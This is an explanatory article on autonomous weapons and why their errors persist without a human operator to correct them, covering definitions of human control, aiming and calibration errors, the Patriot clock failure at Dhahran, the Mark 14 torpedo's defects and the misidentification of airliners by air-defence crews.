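# How autonomous weapons fail when no operator can correct them

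## What an autonomous weapon is and what its operator would have corrected

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People still design it, load it, choose where to release it and switch it on. After that, sensors and software do what a gunner or pilot would otherwise do, and a mistake can continue until somebody notices or the weapon runs out of ammunition. Navies have had such weapons since around 1980 to shoot down missiles at close range. Drones that hunt soldiers on their own are much newer, and an account of their use in combat became public in June 2026.

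The definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same one. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Such a weapon fires at whatever in its surroundings matches a general target profile, so its user doesn't know the specific target or exactly when and where the attack will happen. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and most existing autonomous weapons run on simple rules. A drone that flies itself across a continent is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks its target.

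Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, a person selects a target by choosing an individual object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to qualify. A missile that someone sends at the six tanks on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous, while a mechanically identical missile that someone sends to find any tank of a given model is autonomous.

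### Who can stop it

Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorted weapons by what a person can do once the weapon is working. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) uses the three labels that most of the field uses.

With a person *in the loop*, the machine does nothing further until someone approves the attack. Scharre's example of a semi-autonomous weapon is HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar emissions. The aircrew choose the target radar before they launch. They cannot call the missile back, but their approval covers only one attack on one target.

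When a person is *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on warships, works this way when its crew set it to automatic. According to the U.S. Navy, the gun itself searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, and performs a "kill assessment" to check whether the target has gone down.

When people are *out of the loop*, nobody can watch the weapon and step in while it works. Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over a wide area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. The HARM missile also destroys radars, and Scharre, in comparing the two, supposes they might even share a sensor and a targeting algorithm. The difference is that no one has chosen the particular radar Harpy attacks.

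These labels can overstate an operator's control, because an operator who cannot act in time is out of the loop even if the manual describes the weapon as supervised. According to the ICRC, supervision is real only if the operator understands the situation, has enough time to act, and has a working link or switch to act with. Operators often lack the time. An anti-ship missile at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, and a sailor may well need longer to notice an error, understand it and reach for a switch. Scharre calls this "the illusion of control" and compares it to offering a steering wheel to an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car at highway speed.

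The label also does not always describe what the hardware can do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could run fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. American policy does not forbid making that switch. The directive's older version neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop", as the think tank CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate".

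### An attack, step by step

The Navy's list for Phalanx is a fair outline of any attack. Splitting it slightly further, into detecting, tracking, identifying, deciding, aiming, firing and assessing, makes it easier to see where a person could step in. The signs of error follow from how the equipment works, but whether real crews notice them has to be observed, and they often don't.

The first step is detection, in which a radar, camera or radio receiver registers a signal strong enough to count as an object. Waves, birds and stray reflections can produce such a signal. A lookout with binoculars can expose a false detection in seconds, and so can a neighbouring ship whose radar shows empty sky. A missed object is harder to catch, because people have no reason to look for it when the screen is empty.

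Software then joins successive detections into a track, the record of one object's position, course, speed and height. When two aircraft cross paths, the software can attach the history of one to the other. An operator may notice the error on the display if a track jumps sideways or a supposed helicopter is doing 900 kilometres an hour. If another ship radios a different height for the aircraft, that is stronger evidence because it comes from a separate sensor.

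Next the software assigns the object to a class, such as hostile missile, friendly aircraft or tank. It may use speed and height, a radio signature, a camera image, or the reply to an IFF signal (identification friend or foe, a radio question that a cooperating aircraft's transponder answers). A person can probably add the most at this step. An operator may hear a pilot answer a radio warning, or see that the tank's gun is a drainpipe on a trailer. Scharre recounts an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which image-recognition networks labelled pictures of static and wavy lines as animals or other objects, with over 99.6% confidence. An operator would have rejected those labels after seeing the pictures, but would have had no grounds to object if the screen showed only the label and the percentage.

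A correctly identified target is not always one to attack. The decision step applies rules about area, time and priority, and it can go wrong when those rules omit a relevant fact. For example, a tank's crew may have climbed out with their hands up, an ambulance may have stopped alongside it, headquarters may have announced a ceasefire, or a friendly patrol may have just radioed from the same village. A person can take in such facts without having planned for them, but a weapon responds to them only if a designer anticipated them and fitted a sensor that registers them.

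Aiming turns the target's position into a direction for the barrel or a course for the missile, with allowances for range, wind and movement. Errors in aiming are almost impossible to see before firing. The crosshairs can sit on the target while the barrel points a tenth of a degree to the left, which puts the shot about 1.7 metres wide at 1,000 metres. After firing, the gunner can see where the shots kick up dust. Shots scatter, so one miss proves little, but if several land to the left, the gunner can infer a constant error and shift to the right. Others can also correct the gunner by radio if the rounds are landing on friendly troops.

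The last step is to check the result. Automatic kill assessment, such as the Phalanx performs, establishes whether the target has stopped flying, but not whether it should have been attacked, so it would count shooting down a friendly aircraft as a success. A person who flies a camera over the wreck or hears the distress call learns that the target was wrong and can stop the next attack.

Much of this evidence appears only after a weapon has fired. False tracks and doubtful identifications can show earlier, but an aiming error usually goes unseen until there has been at least one stray shot, and some mistakes of identity become clear only when someone examines the wreckage. Scharre concedes that a person in or on the loop will not necessarily prevent a failure. He claims only that a person who sees the first wrong attack can prevent later ones, and so limit the weapon's damage potential,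 which is the harm it could do before someone corrects it.

### Unintended engagements

The U.S. Department of Defense aims to avoid *unintended engagements*, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition, which Scharre quotes, referred to force "resulting in damage". The current definition omits that phrase, so on a plain reading it now covers a burst of fire that narrowly misses a friendly helicopter.

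Whether an engagement is unintended depends on what people intended. If a weapon carries out its programming perfectly but the programming leads it to attack a school bus, the engagement is still unintended. If it destroys the wrong village because a commander deliberately chose that village, the engagement is not unintended. Missing an enemy tank is not an unintended engagement either, unless the shell goes on to hit someone's house.

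The same directive defines *failure* more broadly, as any real or perceived loss of intended function. The department's list of causes includes human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, supply-chain tampering and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by never firing.

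These definitions may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) warned that an update that significantly weakened safeguards and reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately provoke such incidents to get American forces expelled from allied territory.

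### Where the error starts

The cause of a wrong attack largely determines how anyone could discover it. If the fault is confined to one weapon, such as a misaligned sight, a cracked lens or a drifting gyroscope, comparing that weapon with a working one beside it exposes the fault, and withdrawing it solves the problem.

That comparison fails when the flaw is in a shared design, because every copy has the same flaw and their matching results look like confirmation. Some such flaws are close to certain in any large program. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code, so even at those lower rates, every F-35 would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would presumably never matter, but nobody can know in advance which ones will.

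A weapon can also fail without a malfunction or design error, because someone has used it in a setting its designers never intended. Image-recognition software tuned on desert roads may be useless in snow. Such a weapon passes every check in the workshop, so the person who catches the problem has to know both what the weapon was built for and the conditions it is operating in. The ICRC makes a related distinction between reliability, which is how often a system fails, and predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A long record of reliability in one setting is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in another.

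Real failures do not always fit a single category. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. The aircraft shared a software flaw that had no effect until they met a condition the testers had missed. Scharre classes the incident as an unexpected interaction with the environment, but "design flaw" would fit as well. Enemy action can also be hard to classify, since a decoy may exploit a weakness that every copy shares or create conditions that no designer planned for. The categories are still useful because they call for different corrections. A mechanic can fix a single faulty unit, but a software flaw requires correcting every copy, and a weapon in the wrong surroundings has to be removed from them.

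### Where such weapons stand in 2026

Automatic defensive weapons are nearly 50 years old. The U.S. Navy tested Phalanx aboard the USS *Bigelow* in 1977, and production began the next year, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. In a 2017 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Most guarded ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, in places with few civilians, for limited periods and with a person watching. Sentry guns that could pick out people still needed someone's permission to fire. In 2019 the ICRC wrote that no weapon in use attacked human beings without human authorisation.

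That statement is probably out of date. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* about a test in which drones killed soldiers whom no person had selected. The magazine published his account on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and struck without a human taking part in the final decision. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware. Ukrainian forces later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

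Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Small Wars Journal reports that he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. However, the account does not depend on exotic technology, since drones that fly without a live link are already common in Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) discusses both this account and a similar report of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

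If the account is accurate, people were involved in the Bakhmut test at two points, when they chose the area and when they inspected it afterwards. The drones had instructions to destroy anything inside it. With a target profile that broad, they hardly had to identify targets at all, and a medic or a farmer in that field would have fitted it as well as a rifleman. The pilots who flew over later could count the dead, but it was too late to call off the attack.

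## Mis-zeroed sights and other aiming, calibration and manufacturing errors

A weapon can identify the right target, follow every rule about when to fire and still hit something else if its barrel does not point where its sensor points. Soldiers guard against this by *zeroing* the sight, adjusting it so that shots land where they aim at a chosen range. The shooter fires a few rounds at a paper target, finds the centre of the holes, and turns the sight's screws until the crosshairs rest on it. The sight sits a few centimetres above the barrel, and a bullet starts to fall as soon as it leaves the muzzle, so the line of sight and the bullet's path meet only near the chosen range. At other distances the shooter has to allow for the gap.

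A gun that aims itself needs the same adjustment, which engineers call *boresighting*. Its sight is a camera or a radar, and its zero is a set of stored numbers that give the angle between that sensor and the barrel.

### How a sight loses its zero

The miss distance is the range multiplied by the tangent of the angular error. For small angles, the tangent is nearly equal to the angle in radians, so gunners often work in milliradians (thousandths of a radian, each about 0.057 degrees). An error of 1 milliradian puts a shot 0.8 metres off at 800 metres and 3 metres off at 3 kilometres.

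Very small faults can produce an error that size. If a sight's mount is 150 millimetres long, a piece of grit 0.15 millimetres thick under one end tilts it by 1 milliradian. The parts may fit together that loosely when they leave the factory, or a soldier may take the sight off to clean it and put it back slightly crooked. Recoil and rough roads loosen screws. Sunlight on one side of a barrel makes that side expand, which bends the barrel. An inspector who test-fires a sample of finished guns can catch an assembly fault, but not damage that happens later, such as a knock in the back of a truck.

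Wear works differently, because it changes the speed of the shot. *Supplement to Parametric Study of Advanced Forward Area Air Defense Weapon System* (Weiss, 1974), a study of anti-aircraft guns for the U.S. Army, estimates the effect of shells leaving a 35-millimetre gun 20 metres a second faster or slower than the speed its computer uses. For an aircraft at the midpoint of its path past the gun, the effect is about the same as a constant aiming error of 3 mils (about 3 milliradians).

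In the best-documented recent case, the American company EOTech sold the U.S. military holographic rifle sights that it said would work from −40 to 140 degrees Fahrenheit (−40 to 60 Celsius). By early 2006 EOTech knew that the point of aim drifted away from the point of impact in heat and cold, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Files and Simultaneously Settles False Claims Act Lawsuit*. The department's announcement, reprinted by the website BlueSheepdog, put the drift in some models at 6 to 12 minutes of angle (1.7 to 3.5 milliradians), or 17 to 35 centimetres at 100 metres. EOTech and its parent company L-3 admitted in the settlement that EOTech had known of the drift, as Hunting Retailer's *EOTech Sight Maker L3 Settles $25 Million Lawsuit* reported. More than four months later the military had neither recalled nor replaced the sights, according to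 DSIAC's *U.S. Special Operations Units Using Faulty Rifle Sights*.

Weapons that use two sensors can also miss because the sensors are misaligned with each other. In some air-defence systems, one radar follows the target, another follows the missile, and a computer steers the missile towards the target. According to a U.S. patent, *Predicted-Corrected Projectile Control System*, a 2-mil difference in elevation between the two radars makes the missile miss by about 10 metres at 5 kilometres, even if everything else is perfect. Radars tend to drift out of alignment, and driving them across country makes it worse. A misaligned radar was also one of a chain of errors that led an Iranian air-defence unit to shoot down an airliner, Flight PS752, in 2020.

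It is hard to establish how often weapons in the field are out of alignment. Weiss noted that nobody had collected data on the causes and size of such errors in service. He thought it "unduly optimistic" to expect proving-ground precision from crews under stress in bad weather, and mentioned informal reports that units fell short of it even in peacetime.

### Bias and dispersion

Even a well-zeroed gun scatters its shots, because cartridges differ slightly, the barrel flexes, and the wind gusts. *Dispersion* is this random scatter of shots around their average. *Bias* is a constant aiming error in every shot, and a lost zero is the most obvious example.

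The difference greatly affects the chance of a hit. Suppose a gun's sideways and vertical errors at 800 metres are independent, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 metres. The target is a disc with a radius r of 0.25 metres, roughly the size of a man's chest. If the shots are centred on the target, the chance of a hit is 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²), or 29% per shot.

If the sight is off by 1 milliradian, the centre of the pattern moves 0.8 metres to one side. The density of shots falls with distance d from the centre as exp(−d²/2σ²), so at the middle of the disc, now 0.8 metres away, it is a thirty-fifth of its peak. The density is somewhat higher at the disc's near edge, and adding it up over the whole disc gives a hit chance of 1.4%, about a twentieth of what it was.

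Firing more rounds doesn't correct a constant aiming error. The random errors partly cancel, but the average point of impact still settles 0.8 metres from the target. The standard deviation of that average is σ, the standard deviation of a single shot, divided by the square root of the number of shots. After ten shots it is less than 0.1 metres.

A shooter who sees where the first round lands can do much better. Say the target stays still, the first round strikes 0.9 metres to the right, and the shooter moves the aim 0.9 metres to the left. The correction is imperfect because it includes the first shot's random error, but each later shot has a 16% chance of hitting. A shooter who instead corrects after every round, using the average of all the impacts so far, gets most of the way back to a proper zero within ten shots.

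| Ten shots at 800 metres | Expected hits | Chance that the tenth shot hits |
|---|---|---|
| Sight correctly zeroed | 2.9 | 29% |
| 1 milliradian off, no correction | 0.14 | 1.4% |
| 1 milliradian off, one correction after the first impact | 1.4 | 16% |
| 1 milliradian off, correction after every impact | 2.2 | 27% |

The uncorrected gun would need about 70 rounds on average to hit the target once. An autonomous gun whose only feedback is whether the target is still there might well fire all of them, because a miss and a hit that the target survives would give it the same data.

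In this example, a person standing 0.8 metres to the side of the target is at the centre of the pattern and has the 29% chance of being hit by each shot that the target would have had if the sights were correctly zeroed. Over ten shots, that person has a 97% chance of being hit at least once. The person could be a hostage, a medic kneeling beside a casualty or another enemy soldier; if nobody is there, the burst is wasted. A rule that allows firing only when the target is clear of bystanders gives no protection if the software measures the clearance from the point of aim. The harm also grows with precision. A gun with a scatter of 0.57 metres, nearly twice as large, would hit the intended target with 3.6% of its shots instead of 1.4%, because more of them would land on it by chance.

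Weiss allowed for this effect when he calculated how bias weakens a real gun. He modelled a battery firing 140 rounds in seven seconds at a dive bomber that releases its bombs at 2 kilometres, using the best scatter for each case. When the aircraft's manoeuvring was the only source of bias, the chance of shooting it down was 28%. An extra 3 mils of misalignment cut that to 17%, and an extra 4 mils to 13%. These losses are smaller than in the rifle example, mainly because the bomber's manoeuvres had already pulled the shots off centre and the gun could spread its fire to compensate.

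Whether an error counts as bias or dispersion depends on the period considered. A steady crosswind shifts every shot in a burst the same way, so it is a bias for that burst, but over a year of firing the effect of wind averages out. Weiss also described "aim wander", an error that drifts slowly enough for neighbouring shots to share most of it. Zeroing turns dispersion into bias, because a random error in judging the centre of the pattern shifts every later shot the same way. A soldier who zeroes the example gun at 800 metres with three rounds will typically misjudge the centre by about 0.17 metres in each direction.

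### Guns that correct their own aim

A machine can also track its shots and correct its aim, as the Phalanx automatic naval gun does. According to the Navy training text at Navy Advancement, its radar follows both the incoming missile and the outgoing rounds, and the fire-control system adjusts the gun's aim. The computer repeatedly measures the gap between the rounds and the missile and moves the barrel to close it, a process the U.S. military calls closed-loop spotting.

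The rounds' flight time limits this method somewhat, because a correction cannot begin until the first rounds have come near the target. Phalanx rounds leave the barrel at about 1,100 metres a second, so they need at least 1.4 seconds to cover 1,500 metres. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) gives a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, at which the gun fires about 100 more rounds in that time. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire. Because of the delay, a closed loop can remove only errors that last much longer than the shell's flight. It does nothing about random scatter, and little about a target that changes course every second.

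Within those limits the method is powerful, partly because nobody has to know what caused the error. Before the Second World War, American anti-aircraft crews calibrated their guns by firing at a chosen point in the sky, observing the bursts through a rangefinder and entering a correction. Weiss recounts that for years this removed an error nobody had traced. During the war, someone finally discovered that the machine used to compute the 90-millimetre gun's firing tables had a wrong gear ratio, which made the tables wrong for every gun.

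Weiss expected a closed loop to improve a gun's effectiveness less than twofold if the crew had already calibrated it with the best equipment, but more than fourfold in realistic combat. The second figure was a forecast, and he wanted trials in harsh conditions to check it. He also recommended firing a few calibration rounds every morning or after every move, at several points in the sky, because a crosswind and a sideways misalignment can look identical from a single direction.

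Homing weapons are less sensitive to misalignment because they carry their sensors towards the target. If a drone steers itself by camera, an angular error that shifts its aim by 0.8 metres at 800 metres shifts it by only a centimetre at 10 metres, so a slightly crooked camera is usually a minor problem. Lost zeros are mostly a danger in guns, unguided rockets and missiles steered by a distant radar.

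Self-correction can fail because the check can have the same fault it is meant to detect. If a radar places both the target and the shells 1 milliradian too far left, the two errors cancel in the measured gap, and the gun still hits. But the gun can miss when the error affects only one of them. Near the surface of the sea, for example, a radar may pick up a low missile's reflection in the water and place the missile too low. The gun can then direct its rounds to a point below the missile while the measured miss is zero.

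Some proposed designs that Weiss examined could not measure a shell's distance, so they calculated from ballistics when it should be level with the target and checked its direction at that moment. Weiss called these designs "blind" to errors along the target's line of flight, such as those from a wrong shell speed, because the computer would have used the same wrong speed to aim the gun and to time the check.

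Watching where rounds land does not reveal that a weapon is firing at the wrong target. On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar-guided missiles. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, two to three miles away, fired a burst at the chaff. An estimated four rounds struck the *Missouri*, and one went through a guest cabin, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. Nobody was hurt. The Pentagon account places the burst during a real Iraqi missile attack and calls it a malfunction. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, during a false alarm that began with smoke on the shore. Either way, better aim would only have put more rounds through the chaff, which would still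 have flown on towards whatever lay behind it.

During an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on USS *El Paso* shot down a target drone, then fired again at the wreck as it fell towards the sea. Rounds hit the bridge of another ship, USS *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 aircraft. The cause was at first thought to be a mechanical failure but turned out to be human error, according to TWZ's *The Last Time a Japanese Warship Shot Down a U.S. Navy Plane*.

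### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On the day the *Jarrett* hit the *Missouri*, a different kind of calibration error contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers when an Iraqi Scud missile struck their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot air-defence battery that should have engaged the Scud did not fire. Congress asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office, to find out why, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

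When a Patriot radar detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It then examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. A badly placed gate is like a mis-zeroed sight in that it is aimed at the wrong place, so the missile passes outside it.

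The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. The computer multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds, but 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer's registers held 24 bits, so the stored value was too small by about one part in a million. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives the exact fraction as 2⁻²⁰. Each tick came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the total error was 0.3433 seconds.

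A Scud covers a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated that the gate moved 7 metres off centre after one hour of running, 55 metres after eight, 137 metres after twenty and 687 metres after a hundred. Officials told the auditors that tracking failed once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened at about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100, so its gate was about two and a half gate-widths out of place. (The 687 metres assumes a missile speed of some 2,000 metres a second. At the Scud speed that GAO gives elsewhere, about 1,700, the shift would be nearer 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

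Skeel pointed out that the rounding error alone should not have caused this failure. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both pulse times are short by the same fraction, the difference between them is almost exactly right. But programmers had been modifying the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change added a more accurate way of converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not put it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled as they would have without the change, and the whole accumulated error appeared in the result.

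Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The Army's Patriot office, which could have ordered a restart, received Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. It released a software correction on 16 February, but did not use the data to work out when tracking would fail altogether. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery for that long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

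*Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, blames the distance between the Patriot's developers and its users. The designers expected a mobile system that would spend a few hours in one place, shooting at aircraft in Europe, but in the Gulf it stood still for days to guard airfields and cities. This difference supports the article's explanation, although GAO also gives a more ordinary one, the time it took to arrange transport during the war.

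The soldiers at the consoles had little chance of finding the fault, because an object the system missed did not appear on their screens. Recordings could have revealed the drift, but the Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones for fear that the devices might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Army learned of the problem from their recordings.

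A correct clock would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might not have saved the 28 people killed. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

Israeli recorders exposed the Patriot's error because they did not rely on the assumption that had gone wrong. By contrast, the U.S. Navy's instrument for checking the depth of the Mark 14, its main submarine torpedo at the start of the Second World War, was for years wrong in the same way as the mechanism that controlled the depth. The Mark 14 was not an autonomous weapon, since a captain chose the ship to attack, but nobody could correct its depth or its detonator once it had left the tube.

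Some of the Navy's torpedo problems came from manufacturing. *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, describes how an Illinois plant plated the insides of the Mark 15, a destroyer torpedo, with zinc because cadmium was scarce. The zinc corroded, clogged the strainers and stopped engines, and the Bureau had to recall torpedoes and have them replated. The plant had struggled from the start because much of the knowledge needed to build torpedoes existed only in craftsmen's memories and foremen's notebooks. These defects were expensive, but a stopped engine is easy to notice. The Mark 14's worst defects were harder to find because each one hid the next, and they were in the design, so every Mark 14 had them.

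The first fault was that the Mark 14 ran on average 10 feet (3 metres) deeper than the crew had set it, so it could pass under a ship. A water-pressure gauge controlled the depth, and designers had moved it to near the tail, where the flow of water around the moving torpedo gave a false reading. The Bureau had also increased the explosive in the warhead from 507 to 668 pounds, and the extra weight upset the torpedo's balance.

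The naval station at Newport tested every torpedo and sent it out with a log of its performance, so that a crew could allow for that torpedo's quirks. The depths in the log came from a recorder inside the torpedo. Like the depth control, the recorder worked by water pressure and sat in the wrong place, so the two instruments agreed. Newport occasionally fired a torpedo through nets, which showed the true depth, and the results differed from the recorder's. But nets sag and drift in a current, so the staff trusted the recorder.

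Other practices also hid the error. Newport replaced the warhead on test torpedoes with a buoyant practice head so that they could be recovered, but the practice head resembled the real one less and less as the explosive charge grew. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging it, and nobody measured how far under they went. In 1938 a destroyer command in California saw torpedoes surface with mud on their noses in water 90 feet deep. The Bureau's investigator blamed mainly poor maintenance and rough handling.

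Submarine captains began to complain about their torpedoes soon after the war started. The fleet ran its own net tests in the summer of 1942, and on 1 August the Navy officially announced that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep. The Bureau of Ordnance still didn't know the cause, but once crews knew the size of the error, they easily corrected for it by setting their torpedoes 10 feet shallower. An older torpedo, the Mark 10, ran 4 feet too deep, but this had caused no trouble because the Bureau had told the fleet in January, before crews had fired many.

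Correcting the torpedoes' running depth uncovered a second defect. The Mark 14's secret magnetic exploder was meant to sense a ship's steel hull and set off the torpedo beneath it, where there was no armour. While torpedoes ran too deep, they often passed too far below the ship for the exploder to work, so those failures could not be blamed on the exploder. Sometimes it even made up for the depth error by going off under a hull that the torpedo should have struck. At the right depth, torpedoes met the ship's magnetic field some distance out from the hull, and many exploded early. Submariners thought that about 10% did so, while the Bureau counted no more than 2%. A premature explosion could look just like a hit through a periscope.

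The Navy had hardly tested this exploder against a real ship. According to *Torpedoes*, one shot sank an old submarine in May 1926, and the success ended realistic trials until the war. *A New Perspective*, an article from the Naval Submarine League, reports two tests, both in 1926. Money was one reason for the lack of testing. The Naval Undersea Museum puts the development cost of the Mark 14 and two sister torpedoes at $200,000 in total, about the price of 20 finished torpedoes, and describes tests of live torpedoes on real targets as "almost nonexistent". Secrecy was another reason. The fleet did not know the exploder existed until 1941, so no crew could have reported a problem with it before then.

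On 24 July 1943 Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to switch off the magnetic feature. Torpedoes then had to strike the hull to explode, which exposed a third defect. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's course, so in a hard, square hit the shock pressed it against its guides, and friction slowed it too much to set off the charge. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but the spring was too weak once the Navy made its torpedoes faster.

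On the same day as the order, the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a huge Japanese tanker with its first two salvos and kept firing as the ship lay still. The crew claimed 12 hits from 15 torpedoes, but none exploded after those two salvos. The captain took his last torpedo home for examination, and it was in good condition.

The Bureau had some excuse for its slowness. Crews at the scene could see that something was wrong, but their reports contradicted one another. Some captains claimed hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes, others with fewer than 10%, using the same equipment in the same waters. A mid-1943 report from the submarine command listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 firings. Poor shooting and faulty torpedoes both left the target ship sailing on, and it took tests outside combat to tell them apart. Submariners at Pearl Harbor fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped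 dummy warheads onto steel plates, while the Bureau fired at armour hung in Chesapeake Bay. Both groups found the jammed pin. The Navy made the pin lighter and the spring stronger, and according to NavWeaps the contact exploder worked by September 1943, 21 months after the United States entered the war.

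## How an airliner is mistaken for an attacker

Air-defence crews often fire at an aircraft they have never seen, tens of kilometres away, based on a few numbers on a screen. Unlike the submarine captains who fired the Mark 14, who knew which ship they wanted to sink, these crews may misjudge what their target is, and then a missile that works perfectly kills the wrong people. American sailors shot down an Iranian airliner this way in 1988, and an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020. The two attacks killed 466 people.

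People decided to fire in both cases, so neither was purely a machine error. But the crews worked from radar tracks and transponder replies, as an automatic system would also have to. Investigators have since reconstructed much of what happened, so we can ask which mistakes such a system would have repeated or avoided.

### Identifying an aircraft by radar

A radar sends out pulses and times their echoes. This reveals an aircraft's distance and direction, but very little about its type. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), the report by the American admiral who investigated the 1988 attack, states that the ship's radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size from any angle. Over a warm sea, layers of air also sometimes trap radio waves and carry them far beyond the horizon. Because of this effect, called ducting, a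 ship may receive signals from aircraft still on the ground.

A warship's computer gives each track it forms a number. Warships share their tracks by radio, and two ships may number the same aircraft differently. Their computers then keep one number, and the other becomes free for a different aircraft. Someone who looks up the old number a minute later may get the speed and height of a plane 100 miles away.

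The next step is the IFF query, a coded question that in 1988 came in several modes. Modes I, II and IV were military. Any aircraft could answer in Mode III, usually with a four-digit code from air traffic control.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) can show that an aircraft is probably friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile. The aircraft's transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and airliners lack the equipment to answer a military IFF signal. An aircraft that does not reply could therefore be an attacker, an airliner, a neutral aircraft or a friendly one with a faulty transponder. According to *Machine Failing*, poor IFF contributed to Patriot batteries shooting down two allied aircraft in 2003.

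A civil reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal does not prove that an aircraft is civilian. American crews had observed Iranian military aircraft replying in every IFF mode, including the civil one, and airliners changing their codes as they crossed the Gulf. Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships in April 1988 sent no replies all day. Fogarty concluded that IFF codes are "not absolute determinators" of whether to attack.

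Operators can also compare a track with published air routes and timetables. This works best when routes are few and flights are punctual. In the Persian Gulf, 18 commercial routes covered at least half the navigable water, so an aircraft could easily be on one by chance. Iraqi warplanes also followed these routes to attack ships. The American command first sent its ships airline schedules on 28 June 1988, five days before the shoot-down. A timetable can also mislead operators, because a late flight no longer matches its entry and looks unscheduled.

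The remaining clues to an aircraft's identity are its course, speed and height. An Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and cruised at 450 to 460. Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and reached 500 or more only when intercepting other aircraft, so at many speeds a track could be either. Height was more useful. Fogarty thought a ship would probably not treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet (7,600 metres) as a threat. But every airliner flies lower than that after take-off and before landing, and one whose route passes over a warship also flies straight towards it.

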